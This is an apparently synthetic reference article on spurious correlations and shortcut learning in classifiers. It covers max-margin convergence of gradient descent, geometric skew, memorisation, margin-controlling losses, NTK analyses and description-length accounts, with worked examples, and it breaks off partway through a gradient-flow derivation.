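# Converged solutions and training dynamics in the study of spurious correlations

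## Spurious features and what it means for training to converge

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the input and the correct label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people later use the model. In the standard example, a classifier (a program that assigns labels to inputs) can reach high accuracy on its training pictures by using the background instead of the object, but it then fails on pictures without the usual background. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Some explain it by deriving where training would end up if it ran forever, while others follow how the model changes from step to step. The two approaches do not always agree.

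In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cattle at the seaside, its top five labels described the water and the beach but included no animal, and for another, its most specific animal label was "mammal". Their main experiment measured a broader version of the problem using images from automatic wildlife cameras. A network trained on images from ten camera locations misclassified 19% of new animal images from those locations and 41% of images from locations it had not seen, although the mix of species was similar.

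*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the two-class version as a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on these photographs can reduce its error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a sandy beach.

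### Core features, spurious features and groups

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A core feature, here the animal's shape, determines the label in both training and deployment. Some papers call this an "invariant", "stable" or "signal" feature. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. It is called a shortcut when the model relies on it.

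*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticizes existing studies for lacking precise definitions that separate the two. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition, in which a feature is spurious if, in training but not in deployment, it carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries. This fits blurred photographs, where the shape leaves some doubt about the label and the background helps to resolve it. In sharp photographs, the shape settles the label, so the background adds no information and is not spurious by this definition. Yet classifiers rely on backgrounds in sharp photographs too, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) argue in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that this case is harder to explain. The looser definition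 above covers both kinds of photograph.

Their simplest dataset has one number for each feature. The core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, where p is between one half and one. The examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, cows on grass and camels on sand, form the majority group, and p is their share of the training data. Cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority group. A rule that uses only the background has an average accuracy of p, or 95% when p = 0.95, and an accuracy of zero on the minority group. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. With two labels and two backgrounds, they usually count each of the four combinations as a separate group.

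Two image benchmarks recur in this literature. The first is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto scenes of water or land. They placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so p = 0.95, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The second is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Here the label is blond or dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

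Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, starting from pretrained weights. On new Waterbirds images, its average accuracy was 97.3% (with each group weighted by its share of the training data) and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The CelebA label has two values, so the worst-group accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

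### Why the weights never stop growing

Most of the exact results concern linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Training looks for weights w that make the logistic loss small:

L(w) = Σₙ ln(1 + exp(−yₙ w·xₙ))

An example adds almost nothing to this sum when its score is large and has the right sign, and it adds a lot when the sign is wrong. Gradient descent starts from some w, often zero, and repeatedly steps in the direction that decreases L fastest: w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where η is the step size.

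A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector w puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary. The margin of an example is its distance from that boundary on the correct side, yₙ w·xₙ / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Datasets are often separable when a model has many features and few examples.

On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum. Doubling any w that separates the data doubles every yₙ w·xₙ, which shrinks every term of the loss without bringing any to zero, and doubling it again lowers the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the gradient is nonzero at every finite w, including those that do not separate the data, because its dot product with a fixed separating vector is a sum of strictly negative terms. Gradient descent with a small enough step still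 drives the gradient towards zero, so the weights must grow without bound.

With logistic loss and a single training example, the weight grows like ln t and the loss falls like 1/t, where t is training time. Let x = 1 and y = +1, so that L(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)), and let the gradient descent steps be small enough to treat t as continuous. The weight then rises at the rate 1/(1 + e^w), and starting from w = 0 this gives w + e^w = t + 1. At t = 100, the weight is 4.6 and the loss is about 0.01. At t = 1,000,000, the weight is 13.8 and the loss is about one millionth.

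The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w, since multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change them. The endless growth of w is therefore harmless in itself, and its direction can still converge.

### The theorem on the limit direction

Many directions separate a separable dataset. The max-margin classifier is the one whose closest training example lies as far from the boundary as possible for a given weight norm. Equivalently, it is the shortest vector ŵ for which yₙ ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 holds for every example. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the logistic loss behaves as

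w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every separable dataset and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. Dividing by the norm leaves the direction of ŵ. The result holds from any starting point and for any fixed step size below a threshold. Nothing in the loss mentions margins. The preference comes from the optimiser, and an optimiser's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well is its implicit bias.

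This happens because, late in training, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−yₙ w·xₙ). Suppose yₙ w·xₙ is 10 for one example and 20 for another that is twice as far from the boundary. The closer example then contributes e^10, or about 22,000, times as much. This ratio grows as the weights grow, until almost all further change in w comes from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. A vector that is a non-negative combination of support vectors, and that keeps all other examples further from the boundary, satisfies the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem.

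The direction converges very slowly. For almost every dataset, the gap between the current direction and the limit shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Since ln(t²) is twice ln t, halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. The gap after a thousand steps halves at about a million steps and halves again at about a trillion. This is partly because the step size is fixed. Nacson et al. (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that 1/ln t is the best possible rate with a fixed step size for the family of losses they study. They also show that more aggressive steps, which compensate for the vanishing gradients, improve the rate to ln t/√t for linear models with the exponential loss.

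The theorem is about linear models. Lyu and Li later extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. They also saw the margins of these networks keep growing after the training error reached zero, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about research practice in machine learning.

### Four meanings of "converged"

Papers on spurious correlations often describe a model as converged, and they do not all mean the same thing.

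"Convergence" sometimes means perfect training accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained "to convergence" for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, by which point accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group. But accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each example falls, so it stays the same as the boundary keeps moving after every training example is classified correctly.

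A flat loss curve is another common but misleading sign of convergence. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, which looks flat on an ordinary plot. Over the same period, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5 and the validation error fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss was also misleading, since it rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise watching the validation error instead. When performance on each group matters, even the validation error can mislead, because the majority group dominates the average. The experiments in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) therefore stop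 training according to the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

In the theorem, convergence means that the direction of the weights has settled, and the limit solution is the classifier in that direction. Convergence is slow enough that a run of ordinary length on the logistic loss with a fixed step size will probably stop some way short of that solution. Whether the remaining distance matters depends on the data.

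Finally, a model may have reached a minimum of the expected loss, which is the average loss over the distribution that the training examples come from. This minimum can occur at finite weights even when the training loss has no finite minimum. If a model uses only the spurious feature and gives it a score of size m, its expected loss is p ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + e^m), which is smallest at m = ln(p/(1 − p)). Beyond that point, a larger score raises the loss on the minority more than it lowers it on the majority. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) finds this equilibrium in an idealised version of a two-layer network trained on fresh data at every step. With no core feature present, the spurious weight settles at √ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.48 for p = 0.9. The square root appears because the score is the product of two weights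 of equal size, one from each layer.

A single run can converge in one of the last two senses but not the other. Soudry and colleagues show that if the max-margin classifier gets some share of new examples wrong, the expected loss rises like ln t during training, because the growing weights make the wrong scores larger. The direction of the weights then settles while the model moves away from the minimum of the expected loss.

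### Three measures of reliance

In some papers, convergence refers to individual features. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the logits (raw output scores) from the spurious features converge much faster than those from the core features. Such a comparison requires a measure of how much a model relies on each feature, and there are several.

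In a linear model, the obvious measure of reliance on the spurious feature is its share of the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues plot w_sp/√(w_core² + w_sp²), where w_sp and w_core are the weights on the spurious and core features. The spurious weight alone would be uninformative because all the weights grow during training. For a two-layer network, LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's weight vector into a core part, a spurious part and a remainder, and track the length of each. The share is sensitive to small changes, but it depends on the units of the features and does not translate directly into errors. On the four-point dataset, weights of 1 on the core feature and 0.5 on the spurious one give a share of 0.45. A cow on sand then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is still classified correctly. With the same weights, a half-hidden cow with a core feature of only 0.4 would score 0.4 − 0.5 =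 −0.1 and be misclassified.

Testing on data with the correlation flipped measures the errors directly. Nagarajan and colleagues train with p above one half and test on data in which the spurious feature always disagrees with the label, so that every cow stands in a desert. In their set-up this amounts to measuring accuracy on new minority examples, which is similar to worst-group accuracy. The test can miss changes in the model, because reliance on the spurious feature can grow for a long time before any prediction changes. It also requires new images. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues were overparameterised, with enough parameters to fit every training example, noise included, so their near-perfect accuracy on the minority images they had trained on is little evidence of which feature they use. For Waterbirds, the experimenters could create as many rare combinations as they needed for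 testing by pasting images together, but for CelebA they were limited to the rare portraits that exist.

A linear probe measures whether the network contains the feature in readable form. The experimenter freezes the network and fits a linear classifier that predicts the feature from the activations of an inner layer. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the output may not depend on it. Deep feature reweighting, a well-known remedy, relies on this difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that it assumes the network has learned both the core and the spurious feature but makes little use of the core one. They say this assumption still lacks theoretical justification. Conversely, in their simulations with weaker correlations, the network ends up classifying both groups correctly, but some neurons remain dedicated to the spurious feature, and a probe would presumably still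 detect it.

### Two questions about a training run

When gradient descent starts from w = 0, every example has the same weight in the gradient, so the first step depends on how many examples each group has, and a larger p gives a larger push towards the background. Close to the limit, only the support vectors affect the classifier, so adding ten copies of every majority example would leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore distinguish a geometric skew, an arrangement of the points that makes even the max-margin classifier use the spurious feature, from a statistical skew, an imbalance in group sizes that makes gradient descent use it when stopped at a finite time. Studies of shortcut learning ask both which solution a training run approaches and what the model is like at step t of that run.

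## Theorems about the solution that training approaches

For a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss, the limit solution is the max-margin classifier, so whether it relies on the background depends only on where the training points lie. A dataset with two numbers per picture shows how (the arithmetic is this reference's own).

In every majority example, let the core feature and the spurious feature both equal y. In every minority example, let the core feature equal my and the spurious feature −y, with m at least 1. If m = 2, the animals on the unusual background have shapes twice as distinctive as the rest. Let a be the weight on the core feature and b the weight on the spurious feature. The signed score of an example is y times its score, which is positive when the prediction is right. The max-margin classifier is the shortest pair of weights that gives every example a signed score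 of at least 1:

minimise a² + b² subject to a + b ≥ 1 (majority) and ma − b ≥ 1 (minority).

For m between 1 and 3, both constraints hold with equality at the solution. Adding them gives (m + 1)a = 2, and therefore

a = 2/(m + 1), b = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

At m = 1, b = 0, so the classifier ignores the background. At m = 2 the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and at m = 3 both are 1/2. They stay at 1/2 for larger m because the minority constraint then has slack.

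The core feature alone separates these points perfectly, with a = 1 and b = 0, but the majority is then at a distance of 1 from the boundary and the minority at a distance of m. Tilting the boundary can make these distances equal, and at m = 2 the closest example is then 1.34 away instead of 1. The tilt causes no training errors, but it can cause errors on a new cow on sand whose shape is unclear. At m = 2, such a cow with a core value of c has a signed score of (2c − 1)/3, which is negative when c is below one half.

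Duplicating a point does not change the max-margin classifier, so the solution is the same at p = 0.5 and p = 0.999.

### Geometric skew

The gap between the two groups when m is above 1 is a geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues arrived at the idea by asking why classifiers rely on the background even in tasks where they have no obvious need to. They define such easy tasks by five constraints, each of which excludes a simpler explanation of failure:

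1. The core features fully determine the label, as in sharp photographs, so the background adds no information.
2. The core features have the same distribution in training and deployment. Otherwise a classifier could fail simply because the new animals are harder to recognise.
3. Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent.
4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B. A large number of weakly correlated spurious features could add up to one that is right on every training example.
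5. The input lists the core and spurious features separately. If one input were the sum of the two, it could always have the right sign and still change with the background.

Even when the distribution satisfies the third constraint, a finite sample can look like the example with m above 1, where animals on the unusual background have more distinctive shapes. The large majority group will probably contain a few very unclear shapes that the small minority group lacks, so the closest minority point will probably lie further from the boundary than the closest majority point.

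Nagarajan and colleagues checked for this pattern in MNIST images of handwritten digits, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed each image through a fixed layer of random features and fitted a max-margin classifier to growing numbers of images. The norm that the classifier needed to give every image a signed score of at least 1 grew with the number of images. The same happened on CIFAR-10. They take this growth as given, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

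Their theorem follows from comparing two classifiers. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on the core features alone that gives every training example a signed score of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest that does so for the minority. Take B = 1. The first classifier is w_all. The second puts a weight of 1 on the spurious feature and 2w_min on the core features, so its length is √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²). Each minority example gets −1 from the spurious feature and at least 2 from the core features. Each majority example gets 1 from the spurious feature, which is enough provided that w_min leaves the majority on the correct side. Adding that requirement hardly changed the length of w_min in their experiments. When the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, and the second classifier is shorter.

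Write κ for the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. In its short form, the theorem bounds the max-margin classifier's weight on the spurious feature by

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

At κ = 0.01, the bounds on w_sp are 0.8 and 99. Only the lower bound is informative, and it implies that the model relies heavily on the background. Moving an animal from its usual background to the other one lowers its signed score by 2w_sp, or at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example that started near 1. At κ = 0.9, the bounds are −0.90 and 0.11. Only the upper bound is informative here, and a change of background lowers the signed score by at most 0.22. For intermediate values of κ, the theorem allows a wide range of weights. At κ = 0.5, for instance, w_sp may lie anywhere from −0.41 to 1.

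The short form also omits some conditions. In the example with m = 100, the core-only norms are 1 for all the data and 0.01 for the minority, so κ = 0.01. The short form then implies a weight of at least 0.8, but the actual weight is 0.5. The full theorem has an extra term that is small only when B‖w_all‖ is large, and in this example it reduces the lower bound to zero. When B‖w_all‖ is large, the proof supports a stronger bound of roughly 1 − 2κ instead of 1 − 2√κ. Nagarajan and colleagues note that they did not try to make the bounds tight.

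A classifier can also have a large spurious weight and still make few errors. Suppose that the core feature is y times a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the background, with 950 majority and 50 minority examples. (This arithmetic is again this reference's own.) On average, the smallest of n such numbers is 1/(n + 1), so let the smallest be 1/951 for the majority and 1/51 for the minority. The ratio κ is then 0.054, and the max-margin weights are about 97 on the core feature and 0.90 on the spurious one. By the theorem's standard, the classifier relies heavily on the spurious feature. But it gets a new minority example wrong only if the number drawn is below 0.0093, which happens less than 1% of the time, because most examples score far above 1.

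The damage is greater when many examples lie close to the margin, which tends to happen when there are more features than examples. Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued spurious feature to the digit task. As they raised p from 0.5 to 1, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily on data with the correlation flipped. A ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour had matched the class in training. They explain this drop by the same geometry, since the network needs a larger norm to fit a larger share of the images, but they extend the argument to deep networks by analogy, without a proof.

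### Memorising the minority

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared models of different sizes. They gave minority examples extra weight in the loss, although on separable data these weights don't change the max-margin solution that training approaches. On CelebA, they widened a small ResNet from 1 to 96 units. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing, while networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group test errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random features of each image. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models that fitted every training image had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as the models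 grew.

The largest models classified every minority training image correctly but failed on new ones. They must therefore have fitted those training images through details that do not recur in new images, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising. The reason such a model would use the background and memorise the minority is less obvious, since it could instead use the core feature and memorise the examples that feature misclassifies.

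Their answer is that training approaches the separating classifier with the smallest norm, and each memorised example adds to that norm. In their linear model, an input has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The core feature is the label y plus noise, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1, depending on the background, plus noise. When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so putting weight along one example's noise vector changes that example's score and barely affects the others. Raising a score by c this way adds about c²/σ² to the squared norm, where σ² is the squared length of a noise vector.

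The comparison then depends on how many examples each model must memorise. With 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples, and noise of variance 1 in the core feature, the core feature alone has the wrong sign for about 16% of the examples. A model that ignores the spurious feature must therefore memorise at least 32,000 examples. If the spurious feature is almost free of noise, a model that uses it has to memorise only the 100 minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove more generally that some separating classifier that ignores the core feature has a squared norm of at most a constant plus a term proportional to the size of the minority. They also prove that every separating classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm at least proportional to the size of the whole dataset.

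Their main theorem extends the comparison to classifiers that mix the features. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features and the minority upweighted, the error is below 1/4 in a comparable setting with very large groups. The conditions are severe, since the majority share p must be at least 2000/2001 (0.9995), compared with 0.95 in Waterbirds. The minority must also have at least 100 examples, and the noise in the spurious feature must be very small, with a variance below about 0.004 in the example above.

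In simulations the effect also appears under milder conditions. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples with p = 0.9 and with core features whose noise had 100 times the variance of the spurious features' noise. A model too small to fit all the data reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When they balanced the groups (p = 0.5) or replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the majority was large and the spurious features were informative relative to the core features, as the counting argument implies.

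The argument also implies that discarding majority examples should help, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which kept 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data, with the minority upweighted, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the data matters, though a smaller dataset also changes how training proceeds.

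This theory depends largely on noise in the core feature, so these tasks fail the first of the five constraints above. The theorem therefore does not explain why models rely on backgrounds in sharp photographs.

### Reliance without overparameterisation

A later analysis by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, removes both the noise in the core feature and the excess parameters. In each input, the core feature is exactly y. The spurious feature is By with probability p and −By otherwise, with B > 1, and the other d − 2 features are random noise with variance 1.

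The factor B lets a classifier use the spurious feature with a small weight. With B = 10, a weight of 0.1 on it gives each majority example a signed score of 1 and adds 0.01 to the squared norm. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to give the same score, which adds 1. Relying on the spurious feature misclassifies the minority, but the noise features can correct this. Their weights can be a scaled sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. Before scaling, this sum raises the signed score of each minority example by an amount that grows like d, and it changes the scores of majority examples by random amounts that grow only like √d. If the minority has k examples, raising all their scores by 2 adds about 4k/d to the squared norm, which is small when d is much larger than k.

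Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one if three conditions hold. The minority must be less than a tenth of the n examples, d must be at least C₁k ln(3n), and B must exceed C₂√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A new minority example then gets a negative score from these two features on average, so accuracy on that group is no better than chance. This result is stronger than showing that the spurious weight is nonzero, because Puli and colleagues also give an example of a classifier that has a nonzero spurious weight and still classifies every test example correctly.

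The conditions allow d to be smaller than n, so overparameterisation isn't necessary. But in that case they require the minority's share of the data to be below a multiple of 1/ln(3n). This bound shrinks as n grows, so for any fixed p below 1, the theorem doesn't apply to large enough datasets.

The results of the accompanying experiment are hard to attribute to the limit alone. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with d = 300 on 1,000 examples, with p = 0.9 and B = 10. After 50,000 epochs the training loss was around one billionth, but accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples and about 30% on new minority ones. With about 100 minority examples, the theorem applies to this run only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The early steps of training also heavily favour the spurious feature.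 Starting from zero weights, the first step of gradient descent makes that feature's contribution to the score about 80 times that of the core feature, since B multiplies both the gradient and the feature itself. The low training loss does not show that the direction of the weights has since moved close to its limit.

Puli and colleagues propose changing the solution that training approaches. They call a classifier uniform-margin if it gives every training example the same signed score. In their model with d smaller than n, the only such classifier is one that uses only the core feature, because that feature's signed value is identical in every example. They therefore replace the ordinary logistic loss, which keeps falling as signed scores grow, with four losses that rise again beyond some point. One shrinks large scores inside the loss, so the loss is lowest at a finite score. Another follows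 the logistic loss up to a threshold and mirrors it afterwards. The other two add a logarithmic or squared penalty on the size of the output. The squared penalty is an earlier remedy known as spectral decoupling.

They tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments where the task is to detect toxicity and the spurious features are mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. For the first figure in each pair, they chose the settings and stopping point using group labels on validation data. For the second, they used only class labels.

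| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Shrunken score | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Mirrored at a threshold | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every new loss did better than the ordinary loss in every comparison, but each figure averages only two runs, and the two ordinary CelebA runs that average 72.8% differed widely. The results support margin control as a remedy. They are weaker evidence that the max-margin limit caused the original problem, because the runs used weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing without bound, and the best ordinary CelebA model came from epoch 13. In addition, a loss with a finite minimum changes both the path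 of training and its end.

### Squared loss and the variance within groups

A classifier with uniform margins ignores the spurious feature only when the core feature has the same strength in every example. In the two-number example that opens this section, equal signed scores require a + b = ma − b, and setting both to 1 gives a = 2/(m + 1) and b = (m − 1)/(m + 1). For m between 1 and 3, this is also the max-margin classifier. For larger m, the uniform-margin classifier relies on the background more than the max-margin classifier does.

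*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For the linear networks in the paper's theory, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. The kernel splits the network's output into components called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. With squared loss, the squared distance between output and label, the error in a component shrinks like exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the component's eigenvalue and t is training time. Components with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first.

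Their data consist of round clusters of points. Cluster k holds a share π_k of the data and has its centre at μ_k, and s is the average variance of the clusters. If the centres are perpendicular to one another, the direction of cluster k has eigenvalue s + π_k‖μ_k‖². Larger clusters thus have larger eigenvalues when the centres are equally far from the origin. When training on the squared loss has converged, the weight in that direction has size

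π_k‖μ_k‖ / (s + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

Here group sizes affect the final solution. Suppose p = 0.95, so that two majority clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two minority clusters each hold 2.5%, and let every centre have length 1. With s = 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.32 for a majority direction and 0.024 for a minority one, a ratio of 13. With s = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. As the variance goes to zero, both weights approach 1 and group sizes no longer affect the solution. The two-number example has no variance within its groups, and squared loss gives it the same weights at every p because both constraints can hold exactly.

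Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a two-layer network on four clusters in the plane. Changing the cluster sizes tilted the boundary when the clusters were widely scattered, but did not move it when they were very tight.

Lim and colleagues then consider the squared penalty that Puli and colleagues tested. As the penalty grows without limit, the classifier approaches the direction that squared loss would give, because a strong penalty λf²/2 keeps the output f near zero, where the logistic loss is approximately ln 2 − yf/2. Adding the two and completing the square gives (λ/2)(f − y/(2λ))² plus a constant, which is squared loss with rescaled labels. In their two-layer network, a penalty strength of 1.0 was enough to move the boundary to its squared-loss position. The larger clusters still dominate there, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the bias towards large margins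 is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

This doesn't contradict the gains in the table. A penalty can reduce reliance on the background without ending it, and the best Waterbirds result still left about a fifth of the worst group misclassified. The two models also differ. Puli and colleagues use a core feature that fits every label exactly, so squared loss has an exact solution that ignores the background, whereas Lim and colleagues let all the features vary, and no linear classifier fits their labels exactly. Lim and colleagues' result is the better guide if the core feature varies in strength from one picture to the next, as the shapes of real animals probably do.

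The evidence from image networks is less direct. Lim and colleagues inspected the predictions of a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, and wrote by hand the labelling it seemed to follow. This labelling matched the kernel's components with large eigenvalues better than the true labels did. Because they chose the labelling to resemble the network's predictions, only its match with the kernel is a finding. The theory itself covers linear networks and round clusters. In this theory, earlier learning does not always mean greater final influence, because moving a cluster's centre further from the origin always raises the eigenvalue but lowers the converged weight beyond a certain distance.

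### Choosing a feature by description length

Another theory of the final solution replaces norms with bits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as data compression. A sender who wants to transmit the labels of N pictures can first describe a model and then, for each picture, send only the information that the model's prediction lacks. The expected total, leaving out a part that is the same for every model, is

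L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the average number of extra bits per label. Their hypothesis is that a trained network uses the feature whose model makes this total smallest.

A background rule may have a small L but a larger D, since it is wrong about the minority. A shape rule takes more bits to describe but predicts better. Suppose the shape rule needs 2,000 more bits and predicts every label. If the background rule is right 90% of the time, it needs 0.47 bits per label, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after about 4,300 pictures. If the background rule is right 95% of the time, it needs 0.29 bits per label, and the threshold rises to about 7,000 pictures. These figures are illustrative, but they show the roles of p and N, neither of which appears in the two-number example.

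More data can also make a network less robust. If training pictures come from several environments, such as different camera sites, a model may infer the site from a complicated cue and use a different background rule at each one. That model predicts the training data best but fails at a new site. Marty and colleagues predict that a network will not learn it until N is large enough for its better predictions to outweigh its longer description length.

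To test this, they built a task with handwritten digits in which the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark all carry information about the label. Colour is the simple shortcut. The watermarks come from a bank of random patterns, which a network has to learn one by one to use. To estimate L for a feature, they shuffled the other features and trained networks on larger and larger samples. They then added up how much worse each network predicted the next batch of labels than the final network did. By this measure, a feature that takes few examples to learn has a short description. They also trained networks on the unshuffled data and recorded the dataset size at which the dominant feature changed. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

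The networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their candidate models, each of which uses one feature and ignores the others. The test is also semi-synthetic, with features that the experimenters could shuffle separately, whereas in a real photograph it may be unclear where one feature ends and another begins.

Under the max-margin theorems, more data can also reduce reliance on the spurious feature. In the earlier example with uniformly distributed core values, increasing both groups tenfold, to 9,500 and 500, leaves the spurious weight near 0.90 but raises the core weight from about 97 to about 950. Errors on new minority examples fall from about 0.9% to 0.09%.

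### The length of a run

None of these results gives the number of training steps after which the predicted solution describes the model well. On separable data, weights trained with the logistic loss approach their limit direction at the slow 1/ln t rate described earlier, with constants that depend on the dataset. When m = 1, the limit solution ignores the background for every p below 1. Yet when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear model on 2,048 examples of this kind, the spurious share of the weights seemed to level off at a value that was higher for larger p. This is consistent with the theorem, because runs with the same limit can differ at every finite step.

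Training with squared loss approaches its solution faster, but at different speeds for different groups. In the cluster example with s = 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.485 for a majority direction and 0.035 for a minority one. When the error in the majority direction has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in the minority direction is still at 72%. A model stopped then would favor the majority far more than the converged model, whose majority and minority weights are 0.98 and 0.71 respectively.

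The starting weights create a similar gap. Two runs with different initial weights can share a limit, even if one starts with a large weight on the background. The description-length account allows for pretraining, which can shorten the description of a complex feature, but its formula depends on N and not on t, so it assigns the same feature to a run of one epoch and a run of three hundred. Predicting how the two runs differ requires solving for the weights as a function of time.

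## Linear models solved at every step

In the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues, the core feature always equals the label y, while the spurious feature equals y in a share p of the examples and −y in the rest. A linear model's weights on this dataset have an exact formula at every moment of training. For any p below 1, the solution that training converges to ignores the spurious feature, so any reliance on it during training comes from the path the weights take to that solution.

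Let a be the weight on the core feature and b the weight on the spurious one. Every majority example then has a signed score of a + b, and every minority example has a − b. The derivation uses the exponential loss, e^(−signed score), which closely matches the logistic loss once the scores are large and positive:

L = p e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p) e^(−(a−b)).

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that time is continuous. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

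da/dt = p e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p) e^(−(a−b))

db/dt = p e^(−(a+b)) − (1 − p) e^(−(a−b)).

Adding the two equations gives d(a+b)/dt = 2p e^(−(a+b)), which involves only the majority score. It follows that e^(a+b) grows at the constant rate 2p, starting from 1. Subtracting the equations gives the same result for the minority score with 1 − p in place of p. Therefore

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt), a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

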